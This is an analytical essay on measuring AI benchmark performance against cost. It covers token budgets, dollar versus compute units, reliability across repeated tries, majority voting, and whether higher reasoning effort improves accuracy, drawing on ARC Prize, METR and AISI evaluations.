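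METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm by acting on their own, gained less from a large budget. In November 2025, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget up to then, partly because the interface used more tokens per action. Tokens beyond the first 5 million brought only a modest benefit. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where AISI accepts that large budgets may help less. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's normal procedure, which is to run each task six times up to a limit and then check whether the limit was high enough.

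METR bases its upper bound on a forecast as well as a token budget. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then extended the trend in OpenAI's models by six months on pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was considering. It also treats benchmark results as overestimates of what agents can do in messier real-world work. This upper bound is more convincing than one from a single expensive run, but it depends on the trend, and AISI's results suggest that testing with too few tokens can make a trend look less steep, as well as lower, than it is.

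The March report also suggests choosing a budget by looking for the low point in Irregular's "cost per success", which works the same way as cost per solved task. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so the figure is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong.

That is a good way to estimate what a successful attack would cost, but a poor way to find the limit of what a model can do, because the success rate can keep rising well past the low point. GPT-5.5's low point on ARC-AGI-2, for example, was at low effort, where it solved far fewer tasks than at xhigh. AISI has since started work on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. This is a much better way to find the limit.

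### Results worth almost any price

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. As a benchmark score, that would be a low one, about 9%, but the results that day included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Specialists had worked for years on the conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can beat the standard approximations even slightly.

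Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 4,000 attempts had cost $10,000. The total would have been $40 million, or about $108,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. That price would be absurd for a grid puzzle but probably reasonable for a famous theorem, because once someone finds a proof, everyone can use it. The failed attempts do no harm beyond their cost, as long as people can tell them from the successes.

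Checking the proofs is the weak point. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the rest, mathematicians have to do more of the checking themselves, and their time is also expensive. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error.

People who want to judge scores by cost can accept all of this, since the price of a result only matters relative to its value. The example is evidence against setting a fixed spending cap before anyone knows what the model might find. A $10,000 limit on a whole test is sensible for puzzles that people solve for about $5 each, but it could easily cause evaluators to miss a result worth millions.

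### Curves instead of single scores

The GPT-5.6 system card takes an approach that both sides can accept. For many of its tests, OpenAI shows "a curve across different levels of effort" rather than a single score, and estimates what the model would cost through its paid interface and how long it would take. For some cyber tests, it plots success against output tokens instead. A buyer can look up the score at an affordable price, and a safety evaluator can check whether scores are still rising at the expensive end. OpenAI derives the cost estimates from simulations based on how its models behave in production, and warns that real costs may differ substantially.

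McFadyen and colleagues also recommend curves, and they think both ends matter for safety because the expensive end shows what a well-resourced attacker could do and the cheap end shows what almost anyone could. According to OpenAI's August update, the company tests what its models can do at maximum effort, but tests whether they behave safely (for example, whether they produce content OpenAI disallows) at the lowest effort, because that covers the vast majority of use.

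### What a ceiling says about dependable use

Critics of the any-price view can reply that knowing a model's best performance is of little help to someone who needs it to work every time. METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only about 30 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can both complete AISI's simulated network attack, so their best performance on it is the same, but GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10.

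How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. A mathematician can discard ten bad proofs and keep the good one. An attacker may be able to do the same, although OpenAI notes that repeated attempts could be easier to detect. A hospital that uses a model to read charts needs it to be right on the first try for every patient.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this kind of dependability with 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote each original question so that at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed surface details but kept the task the same. They dropped any original that fewer than three of four people answered correctly.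 After further checks, 136 families of four questions remained.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score is the chance that a model is right 16 times out of 16, with four tries at each question in a family. If a model gets question *j* right $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A single wrong answer can greatly lower the strict score. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers to a family right has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but its strict score for that family is 33%, because four tries drawn from the six will include the wrong one two times out of three.

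| Model | One try | At least one of 4 tries | All 4 tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and each could solve at least one question in every family, but they averaged 86% on the strict score. Small differences between models were also larger on the strict score. Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and more than 29 points behind on the strict score.

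Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, but their own figures for the best model suggest otherwise. GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly changes whether it needs one right answer in four tries or four out of four, which means it nearly always gets the same 98% of questions right and the same 2% wrong. It looks fully capable at the family level only because a family counts as solved if the model solves any one of its four questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model always misses and half from answers that vary between tries.

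The researchers deliberately looked for questions that trip models up, so the 86% also doesn't estimate how dependable these models are in everyday use. It doesn't show that people are more consistent, either. The human testers were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, but each had only one try and none saw the variants. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have got 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

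More reasoning improved dependability, but mainly on text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. Measuring only whether the model could ever solve a family would not have shown this improvement, because that score was already 100% at low effort. On tasks that depend on seeing a picture correctly, the same increase in effort raised the strict score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, so more reasoning would probably do little to fix most of the remaining mistakes.

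## Whether price per task measures the resources used

Buyers need to know a model's price in dollars. ARC Prize also treats that price as evidence of efficiency, which assumes that a dollar buys roughly the same amount of computation from each model. The o3-preview test is a good check on this assumption because ARC Prize has revised the cost twice without rerunning the model.

### One run at five prices

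OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its price. In December 2024, ARC Prize estimated that the smaller run on the 400 public tasks cost $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. At that rate, the larger run on the hidden tasks would have cost about $3,400 per task, which fits the early estimate of around $3,000. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, and the estimate rose to about $30,000 per task. Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer match for o3's true cost, though still only a proxy, because of the amount of computation o3 used. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

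The current figure is calculated from the token count. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 tasks. At $80 per million tokens, that comes to $456,000, or $4,560 per task. The table below repeats the calculation for each price, including two prices for the version of o3 that OpenAI later released, which differs from the one ARC Prize tested.

| Price assumed | Per million tokens | Cost per hidden task, 6 samples | Cost per hidden task, 1,024 samples |
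|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |
| Released o3, at launch | $40 | $13 | $2,280 |
| Released o3, from June 2025 | $8 | $2.70 | $456 |

The same tokens cost 75 times as much at the highest price as at the lowest. The smaller run took first place on the leaderboard under a $10,000 limit, but at o1-pro's price it would have cost $20,100 and failed to qualify.

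ARC Prize seems to have missed one row when it last updated its table. The smaller run on the public tasks used 111 million tokens and is still listed at $66,772. That is about $600 per million tokens, which matches Towards AI's figure for the o1-pro output price. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per task instead of $167. In the table, a public task therefore looks six times as expensive as a hidden one, although it took fewer tokens. The $200 per task in the *ARC-AGI-2* paper also uses the o1-pro price. The paper's $20,000 for the larger run doesn't match any of these prices.

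A "pro" price may not be the right one to use. If o1-pro and o3-pro apply parallel computation to the ordinary model, as GPT-5.5 Pro does, the price of each token also has to cover attempts that the customer never sees. ARC Prize's token count for o3-preview already includes all 1,024 attempts, so using a pro price may count the repeated attempts twice. The ordinary o3 price might then be the better guess, even though it is for a different version of the model.

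The ordinary price of o3 wasn't stable either. Willison (2025) reported in June that OpenAI had cut it by 80% "for the very same model", and that an OpenAI employee credited engineering improvements. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model* noted that the cut also put OpenAI in closer competition with its rivals on price. Outsiders can't tell from the price whether the cost of running the model fell by 80%, or whether it fell by half and OpenAI accepted a smaller profit.

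### What goes into a retail price

A retail price usually covers hardware, electricity, staff and some profit, though a provider may sell below cost to win customers. Larger models generally take more computation per token, but prices don't follow size closely. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) looked up the cheapest suitable provider for each of 18 models in September 2026. Two of the open models, GLM-5.1 and Mistral-Large-3, have similar total sizes and each use about 40 billion parameters for every token. Size therefore can't explain most of the gap between their output prices, which were $4.40 per million tokens for GLM-5.1 and $0.75 for Mistral-Large-3.

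Discounts also complicate the comparison. Li and colleagues reversed temporary promotions and left out rates that large customers negotiate privately. Caching saves computation, but providers pass on the saving to different degrees. Cached input cost a tenth of the normal input price for GPT-5.6 Sol and a quarter for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers found no separate cache price for o3-pro, so they charged the full rate for history that the model processed again. This probably contributed to its estimated bill of $36,803, more than eleven times that of any other model they tested.

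The offline contests report the cost of computing. *ARC Prize 2025* puts it at 20 cents per task for the winning entry, and ARC Prize (2025) valued the computing for each submission at about $50. The $2.20 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 is a retail price, so it includes whatever Anthropic adds for overheads and profit. Some of the elevenfold difference between the two per-task figures therefore comes from how ARC Prize calculated the costs, but outsiders don't know how much.

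The retail-price rule in ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* is still sensible for closed models, because anyone can look up a retail price and few outsiders know what the models cost to run. ARC Prize's web page on *ARC-AGI-2* gives another reason, that cost is the measure "most directly comparable between human and AI performance".

ARC Prize also published token counts for o3-preview, so anyone can recalculate the cost at a different price. Correcting the result would have been much harder with only the dollar figure.

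### Tokens, operations, energy and time

Token counts don't change when a company changes its prices, so they are better than price for comparing two runs of the same model. They are less useful for comparing different models, because a token from a large model usually takes more computation, and models divide text into tokens differently.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) and its successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), are benchmarks of long command-line jobs that report several measures. The first two rows below come from the original and the last two from the successor. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so models are comparable only within each pair.

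| Model | Tokens per task | Steps or model calls | Minutes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 20.2 million | 314 | 90 | $6.13 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.0 million | 331 | 70 | $19.64 |
| Hunyuan hy4 | 4.4 million | 79 | 103 | $3.71 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20.5 million | 137 | 111 | $18.83 |

Grok 4.20 used fewer tokens and less time than MiniMax M3 but cost three times as much. Hunyuan hy4 and GLM-5.3 took about the same time, but GLM-5.3 used nearly five times as many tokens and cost five times as much.

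A high price per token doesn't always make a model expensive to use. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares six leading agents that are statistically tied on another command-line benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their median token use per run varied by a factor of 7.3. Four of the agents could be compared at list prices, and their median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of these four used the model with the highest price per token.

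Failures also affect these averages, because a stuck agent can keep going for a long time. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $664 on each unsolved task and $101 on each solved one. To account for this, *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which tests 27 models on 191 tasks that require software tools, compares each pair of models only on the tasks both solved. This is a fair way to find out which model is more economical when it succeeds, but a poor guide to the total bill, since the buyer also pays for failures.

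Researchers can get closer to the underlying work by counting arithmetic operations. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, did this for 19 open models on five benchmarks, from school arithmetic to GPQA Diamond. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses. It also has to compare the token with all the earlier ones, a step called attention. For a standard model that reads *P* tokens and writes *G*, the total is approximately

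$$2N(P+G) + 4dL\left(P^2 + PG + \frac{G(G+1)}{2}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of parameters used per token, *L* is the number of layers in the model and *d* is their width. The second term is the cost of attention, which grows with the square of the length. In the researchers' examples, it rises from about 12% of all operations at 4,000 tokens to over half at 32,000. Later tokens in a long chain of reasoning therefore take more work than earlier ones, but a customer normally pays the same for each.

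By this measure, most of the best trade-offs came from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Some small models reasoned for longer than much larger ones but matched them with fewer total operations. Wrong answers took more computation than right ones in 97% of cases, which suggests that the pattern seen on long command-line jobs also holds for single questions.

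Prucs and colleagues also rate each model's efficiency by dividing its average accuracy by the base-10 logarithm of its operations. This rating barely penalises computation. A model with 60% accuracy at $10^{15}$ operations and one with 64% at $10^{16}$ both get a rating of 4, so four extra percentage points of accuracy offset ten times as many operations. The plots of accuracy against operations are more informative.

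Operation counts also leave out memory, which matters because a provider has to keep the whole model in memory even if each token uses only part of it. Moonshot's Kimi-K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token. Counting operations requires details of a model's design that companies rarely publish for closed models, so ARC Prize couldn't use this measure for most of its leaderboard.

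Energy use would reflect the arithmetic, the work of moving data through memory, and the efficiency of the chips. But someone has to measure it inside the data centre, and it would still leave out the cost of buying the chips.

Elapsed time is easy to measure, but it mainly reflects how long the customer waits rather than the resources used. The larger o3-preview run used 172 times as much computation as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long per task, presumably because many of its attempts ran in parallel. Time also depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is.

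Actions, the unit in ARC-AGI-3, measure experience rather than computation, and they don't apply to a puzzle that the model answers in one reply.

None of these units can replace the others. Kapoor and colleagues' advice to use dollars for choosing a product and computation for comparing designs still seems right. When the design is secret, tokens are probably the best available substitute for computation, as long as the runs being compared use the same model.

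### What counts as a success

Rankings by cost also depend on what the buyer wants. Li and colleagues tested their 18 models in Thinkingbox, a simulated workplace where AI agents handle requests such as refunds, insurance claims and access to company software. An attempt succeeds only if it leaves the company's records in the correct state, and a few tasks also require certain content in the final reply. Each model attempted each of 507 tasks 20 times.

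The researchers divided each model's total cost by its number of successful attempts and, separately, by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 trials. The numbers in brackets are the model's rank on each measure.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per success | Tasks solved in all 20 trials | Cost per task solved in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | $0.127 (1) | 82 | $9.76 (3) |
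| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | $0.131 (2) | 128 | $6.80 (1) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | $0.142 (3) | 16 | $33.98 (9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | $0.291 (8) | 231 | $7.45 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | $0.475 (12) | 241 | $13.30 (4) |

GPT-6 Astra moves from eighth place to second because it tends either to solve a task every time or to fail it repeatedly. About 78% of its successes came from tasks it solved in all 20 trials, compared with 39% for GPT-5.4. Kimi-K2.6 looks cheap if one success per task is enough, but it was fully consistent on only 16 tasks.

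The cost per task solved in all 20 trials includes the cost of all 20 trials on every task, so it isn't what anyone would pay for one piece of work. It also depends on the number of trials. With 40, the total cost would roughly double, and some of the solved tasks would probably fail at least once. The measure is more useful for comparing models than for budgeting.

Li and colleagues' costs also leave out the damage a failure can do, such as a refund to the wrong customer. Suppose a business retries each task until it succeeds and pays a fixed amount to correct each failed attempt. On average, GPT-5.4 becomes cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol once a failure costs about 5 cents. Claude Opus 5 becomes the cheapest once a failure costs about $13, but this figure is very uncertain because Opus 5's success rate is only about one point above GPT-5.4's, which is within the margin of error. In such work,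 the difference in price between models could easily matter less than the cost of their mistakes.

### What a person costs

ARC Prize argued for measuring cost in dollars mainly because dollars allow comparisons with people, whom it paid roughly $5 per task for ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The smaller o3-preview run cost about five times as much per task as a person at o3-pro's price, and 40 times as much at o1-pro's price. At the released o3's later price, it would have cost about half as much as a person.

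The human figure for ARC-AGI-2 is $17 per task. Participants received $115 to $150 for attending a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper reports 515 sessions in which people solved 8,277 test grids. Some tasks have more than one grid, so this is roughly 6,000 solved tasks, and total pay was $15 to $18 per solved task. The $17 therefore looks like a cost per solved task, and the fair comparison is with a model's cost per solved task, not its cost per task.

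Most of the $17 per task paid people to attend. ARC Prize thinks the true limit for human cost is probably between $2 and $5 per task. The median attempt at a grid took 2.3 minutes, which would cost $3 to $4 at the rate ARC Prize paid for a session, or about 77 cents at an ordinary wage of $20 an hour.

*ARC-AGI-2*'s launch table lists the same price, $17 per task, for two human scores, 60% for the average person and 100% for a panel. Between two and ten people tried each task, and the panel gets credit if at least two of them solved it. A buyer who wanted the panel's score would have to pay several people per task, which would cost considerably more than $17.

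Whether AI is cheaper than people can depend on which human price is used. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that AI has overtaken people on cost, because GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task. That is about $3.60 per solved task, which is far below the human price of $17 but in the middle of ARC Prize's $2 to $5 range. The choice matters much less for later models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs 6 to 7 cents per solved task, which is below even the human price of 77 cents.

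For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid participants $115 per session, or $12.78 per game, since they attempted about nine games each. They received another $5 for each game they completed. GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort in the more favourable harness cost $17,332. The benchmark has 135 games, so the run cost at least $128 per game, at least seven times what a person earned for completing one. Yet the same run beat the human baseline for actions. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

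ARC Prize also estimated the cost of the energy a player's brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game, about 19,000 times less than the $12.78 fee per game. ARC Prize considers the energy cost a closer comparison with AI because most of the fee pays for people's time and willingness.

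Comparing the cost of the brain's energy with a model's retail price is unfair, because the price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, just as a wage covers much more than the energy used in thinking. Someone hiring help should compare the wage with the retail price. A scientist studying physical efficiency should compare the brain's energy use with the model's, but ARC Prize doesn't report the model's. The brain would probably still use far less. Even if electricity made up only 1% of GPT-6 Astra's price, that electricity would cost at least $1.28 per game, nearly 2,000 times as much as the brain's energy.

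## Whether more reasoning buys more accuracy

The same model can use more compute on a question in two ways. It can reason for longer before it answers, which a higher effort setting makes it do, or it can attempt the question several times and have a person or program select one of the answers. Developers often combine the two, as OpenAI did with o3-preview.

### What repeated attempts can add

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

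$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The *k*th attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so it adds $p(1-p)^{k-1}$ to the chance of solving the problem, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* is 30%, the first attempt adds 30 percentage points, the second adds 21 and the tenth adds 1.2, but every attempt costs the same.

The second attempt adds *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%, at 25 points. When *p* is 2% or 98%, it adds only about 2 points. Extra attempts therefore help most on tasks that a model solves some of the time.

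Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which changes the shape of the curve. The table compares a benchmark where every task has a 30% chance of success with a hypothetical mixed one that has the same average. In the mixed benchmark, the chance of success is 90% for a fifth of the tasks, 25% for two-fifths and 5% for the rest.

| Attempts per task | All tasks at 30% | Mixed tasks averaging 30% |
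|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 54.8% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 82.0% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 98.5% |

On the mixed benchmark, the first fourfold increase in spending adds about 25 points and the second adds about 27. If a score rises by the same amount each time spending quadruples, it grows with the logarithm of spending. Many published curves have roughly this shape, and variation in task difficulty is enough to produce it.

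Real gains can be much smaller than a benchmark's average success rate suggests. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent looks at screenshots and works a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never. To estimate the value of *k* attempts, the researchers used the chance that *k* runs picked from the five include a success. For a task solved *c* times, this is

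$$1-\binom{5-c}{k}\Big/\binom{5}{k}$$

A single run solved 87.2% of tasks on average. The researchers estimate that two runs solve 88.0%, compared with the 98.4% expected if every task had an independent 87.2% chance of being solved on each run. They estimate that five runs solve no more tasks than two runs do. At 53 cents per run, five runs would cost about $2.12 more per task than one and raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

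### When nobody can pick the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct. Like cost-of-pass, it is useful only to a buyer who can recognise the correct answer. Picking at random from 16 attempts costs 16 times as much as making a single attempt and is no more accurate.

Majority voting is a common substitute for a checker. The table shows how well it works on questions with two possible answers, again assuming the attempts are independent.

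| Attempts | Checker, *p* = 60% | Vote, *p* = 60% | Checker, *p* = 40% | Vote, *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 92.2% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 15.4% |

Voting makes a model more consistent, including when it is consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time on half of a test's questions and 40% of the time on the other half, and its wrong attempts at a question all give the same answer. Voting would leave its average score at 50% however many attempts the buyer paid for. A perfect checker, which selects a correct answer whenever any attempt produces one, would raise the score to about 96% with five attempts.

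Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win without a majority. This could help on ARC puzzles, where a grid can be wrong in a great many ways. Even so, o3-preview's larger run on ARC-AGI-1 gained only about 1.6 points for each doubling of computation.

Longer reasoning can include checking, such as when a model tests a proposed rule on the example grids before it answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents that explicitly verified their work, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to check may also be easy to solve.

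### Where the curves flatten

Prucs and colleagues counted arithmetic operations for 19 open models and found that accuracy at first rises roughly with the logarithm of computation, then flattens at a "knee". The knee comes at less computation on school arithmetic than on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. One of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has three effort levels, which allows a comparison within a single model.

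| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

On the first two benchmarks, most of the flattening is probably unavoidable, since a model that scores 95% has little left to gain. AIME is the only one of the four where high effort was clearly worthwhile, and AIME 2025 has just 30 questions. It is also hard to say at what effort level the gains start to shrink. The official AIME scores for the same model are 37.1% at low effort, 72.1% at medium and 91.7% at high, so the larger gain came between low and medium. In the researchers' own tests, it came between medium and high.

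Prucs and colleagues conclude that extra computation can't overcome a model's basic limits, which goes further than their evidence. Each point in their plots is a different model or setting, so the leveling off in accuracy partly reflects differences between models. They also let each model stop on its own and never made one continue.

More reasoning can also add little accuracy when a benchmark is too hard for the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini went from 21% to 42% on ARC-AGI-1 when its reasoning effort rose from low to medium. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same change raised its score only from 1.6% to 2.3%, while the cost per task rose from 5 to 23 cents. A year later, GPT-5.5 gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-2 between the same two settings, because it could solve many tasks that needed more than low effort. Almost all of those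 tasks were too hard for o4-mini even at medium effort.

Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar contrast for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash between OSWorld and its successor, OSWorld2, which has much longer tasks. Scores on both include partial credit.

| Effort | OSWorld score | OSWorld cost per task | OSWorld2 score | OSWorld2 cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 91.6% | $0.108 | 35.3% | $1.88 |
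| medium | 91.6% | $0.221 | 59.9% | $2.92 |
| high | 87.6% | $0.347 | 60.2% | $5.02 |

Raising effort from low to medium doubled the cost on OSWorld without improving accuracy. On OSWorld2, the same change added nearly 25 points for about $1.04 more per task. High effort added less than half a point for another $2.10 per task. A buyer who tested effort settings only on OSWorld would choose low effort and get poor results on longer tasks.

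The drop at high effort on OSWorld is less certain. When the researchers ran GPT-6 Astra five times at one setting, four runs scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%. These are the same two scores as in the Gemini column, so a drop of that size can happen by chance.

### Whether higher effort lowers accuracy

The best-known evidence that more reasoning can reduce accuracy comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them (58%). The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties, so accuracy may have fallen in fewer than half of the runs.

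If effort made no difference, higher effort would still produce equal or lower scores in at least half of the comparisons by chance. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that higher effort doesn't reliably help these agents, but weak evidence that it harms them. The researchers ran most settings only once, and some of the benchmarks have just 50 tasks. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about very long reasoning.

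*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found further problems by recalculating results from the leaderboard's published logs. In one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The grading code ran only if the conversation ended in certain ways. The leaderboard's general-purpose harness often ended it differently, so the code graded only 51% of that harness's attempts, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Grading every attempt raised the harness's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the tasks Liu examined.

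Three of the 36 effort comparisons used this harness on TAU-bench, and these apparently include the two largest drops in accuracy. If more reasoning changed how an agent ended its conversations, the agent's score could have dropped even though it did the job just as well.

Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted costs exactly twice in 70 of 134 runs and correctly in 46. A buyer comparing a doubled run with a correct one would see a price difference that didn't exist. The ninefold cost gap mentioned earlier comes from a benchmark Liu didn't audit, and is too large for doubling to explain. The maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings, but had not recalculated the costs by early November 2026.

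Other tests also showed small gains or none. FutureSearch compared low and high effort on web-research tasks. At high effort, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 49.9% to 47.9% at nearly three times the cost. Claude 4.5 Opus stayed at about 55% while costing 47% more, and Claude 4.6 Opus gained 1.9 points while costing 128% more. Two-point changes could easily be noise, but even if the gain is real, it is small for the added cost.

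More reasoning seems least useful on very simple problems. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of freshly generated exercise, such as sorting a list or finding its average. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models were no more accurate at medium or high reasoning effort than at low.

Some models trained to reason at length did worse than their ordinary versions. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% with about 380 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 69.5% with about 6,800. But the reasoning version of the much smaller Phi-4-mini did better than the original, scoring 70.2% compared with 54.6%. Since the versions differ in training, these results don't isolate the effect of length.

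A low effort setting also differs from a hard limit on tokens. When Srivastava and colleagues capped output at 1,024 tokens, accuracy in one case fell from 72% to 44%, probably because the model often hit the cap before it reached an answer. A steep drop under a cap therefore doesn't show that the questions needed long reasoning.

Buyers can also spend more by using a team of models. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had a main model divide work among others on eight kinds of task. Performance generally improved with cost on competition mathematics and downloading batches of files, but not reliably on five others. The comparison is between different main models, though, so it may mostly show that some waste money by organising the work badly.

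### When higher effort costs less

A model that thinks more about each step of a long task may need fewer steps. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, on OSWorld.

| Effort | Score | Model calls per task | Tokens written per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 33.6% | 56.0 | 1,598 | 492 seconds | $1.40 |
| medium | 57.6% | 32.5 | 4,125 | 268 seconds | $0.59 |
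| high | 59.6% | 37.9 | 5,167 | 337 seconds | $0.81 |

The model wrote more than twice as many tokens at medium effort as at low effort, but cost less than half as much and finished much sooner. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it.

Wasted steps are expensive because an agent has to read its history again at every call. Suppose each step adds *s* tokens to the history and the harness sends all of it every time. The model then reads *s* tokens on the first call, 2*s* on the second and so on, so over *n* calls it reads

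$$s(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

The total input the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so going from 56 calls to 32.5 would cut it by a factor of about 2.9. The actual bill fell by a factor of 2.4, which is plausible given the extra reasoning tokens and the discounts providers offer for cached input.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows a milder version of the same effect. High effort raised its OSWorld score from 75.8% to 89.6%. Its cost rose only from 29 to 31 cents, because the model wrote more but made slightly fewer calls. This saving isn't possible on ARC-AGI puzzles that a model answers in one reply, since there are no later steps to avoid.

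Higher effort doesn't necessarily pay for itself on longer tasks either. Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on OSWorld at low effort, making 18.5 calls per task. At medium effort it made 29.1, which helps explain why its cost doubled. Higher effort pays for itself only if it prevents more wasted steps than it adds, and buyers can find that out only by measuring whole tasks.

### Answers that never came back

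A high effort setting can also make a model look better than it is if the hardest questions go unanswered. ARC Prize ran into this problem in April 2025, when it tested o4-mini and the public release of o3. At high effort, both models often timed out or failed to respond.

The fourth column below recalculates each score with missing answers counted as wrong.

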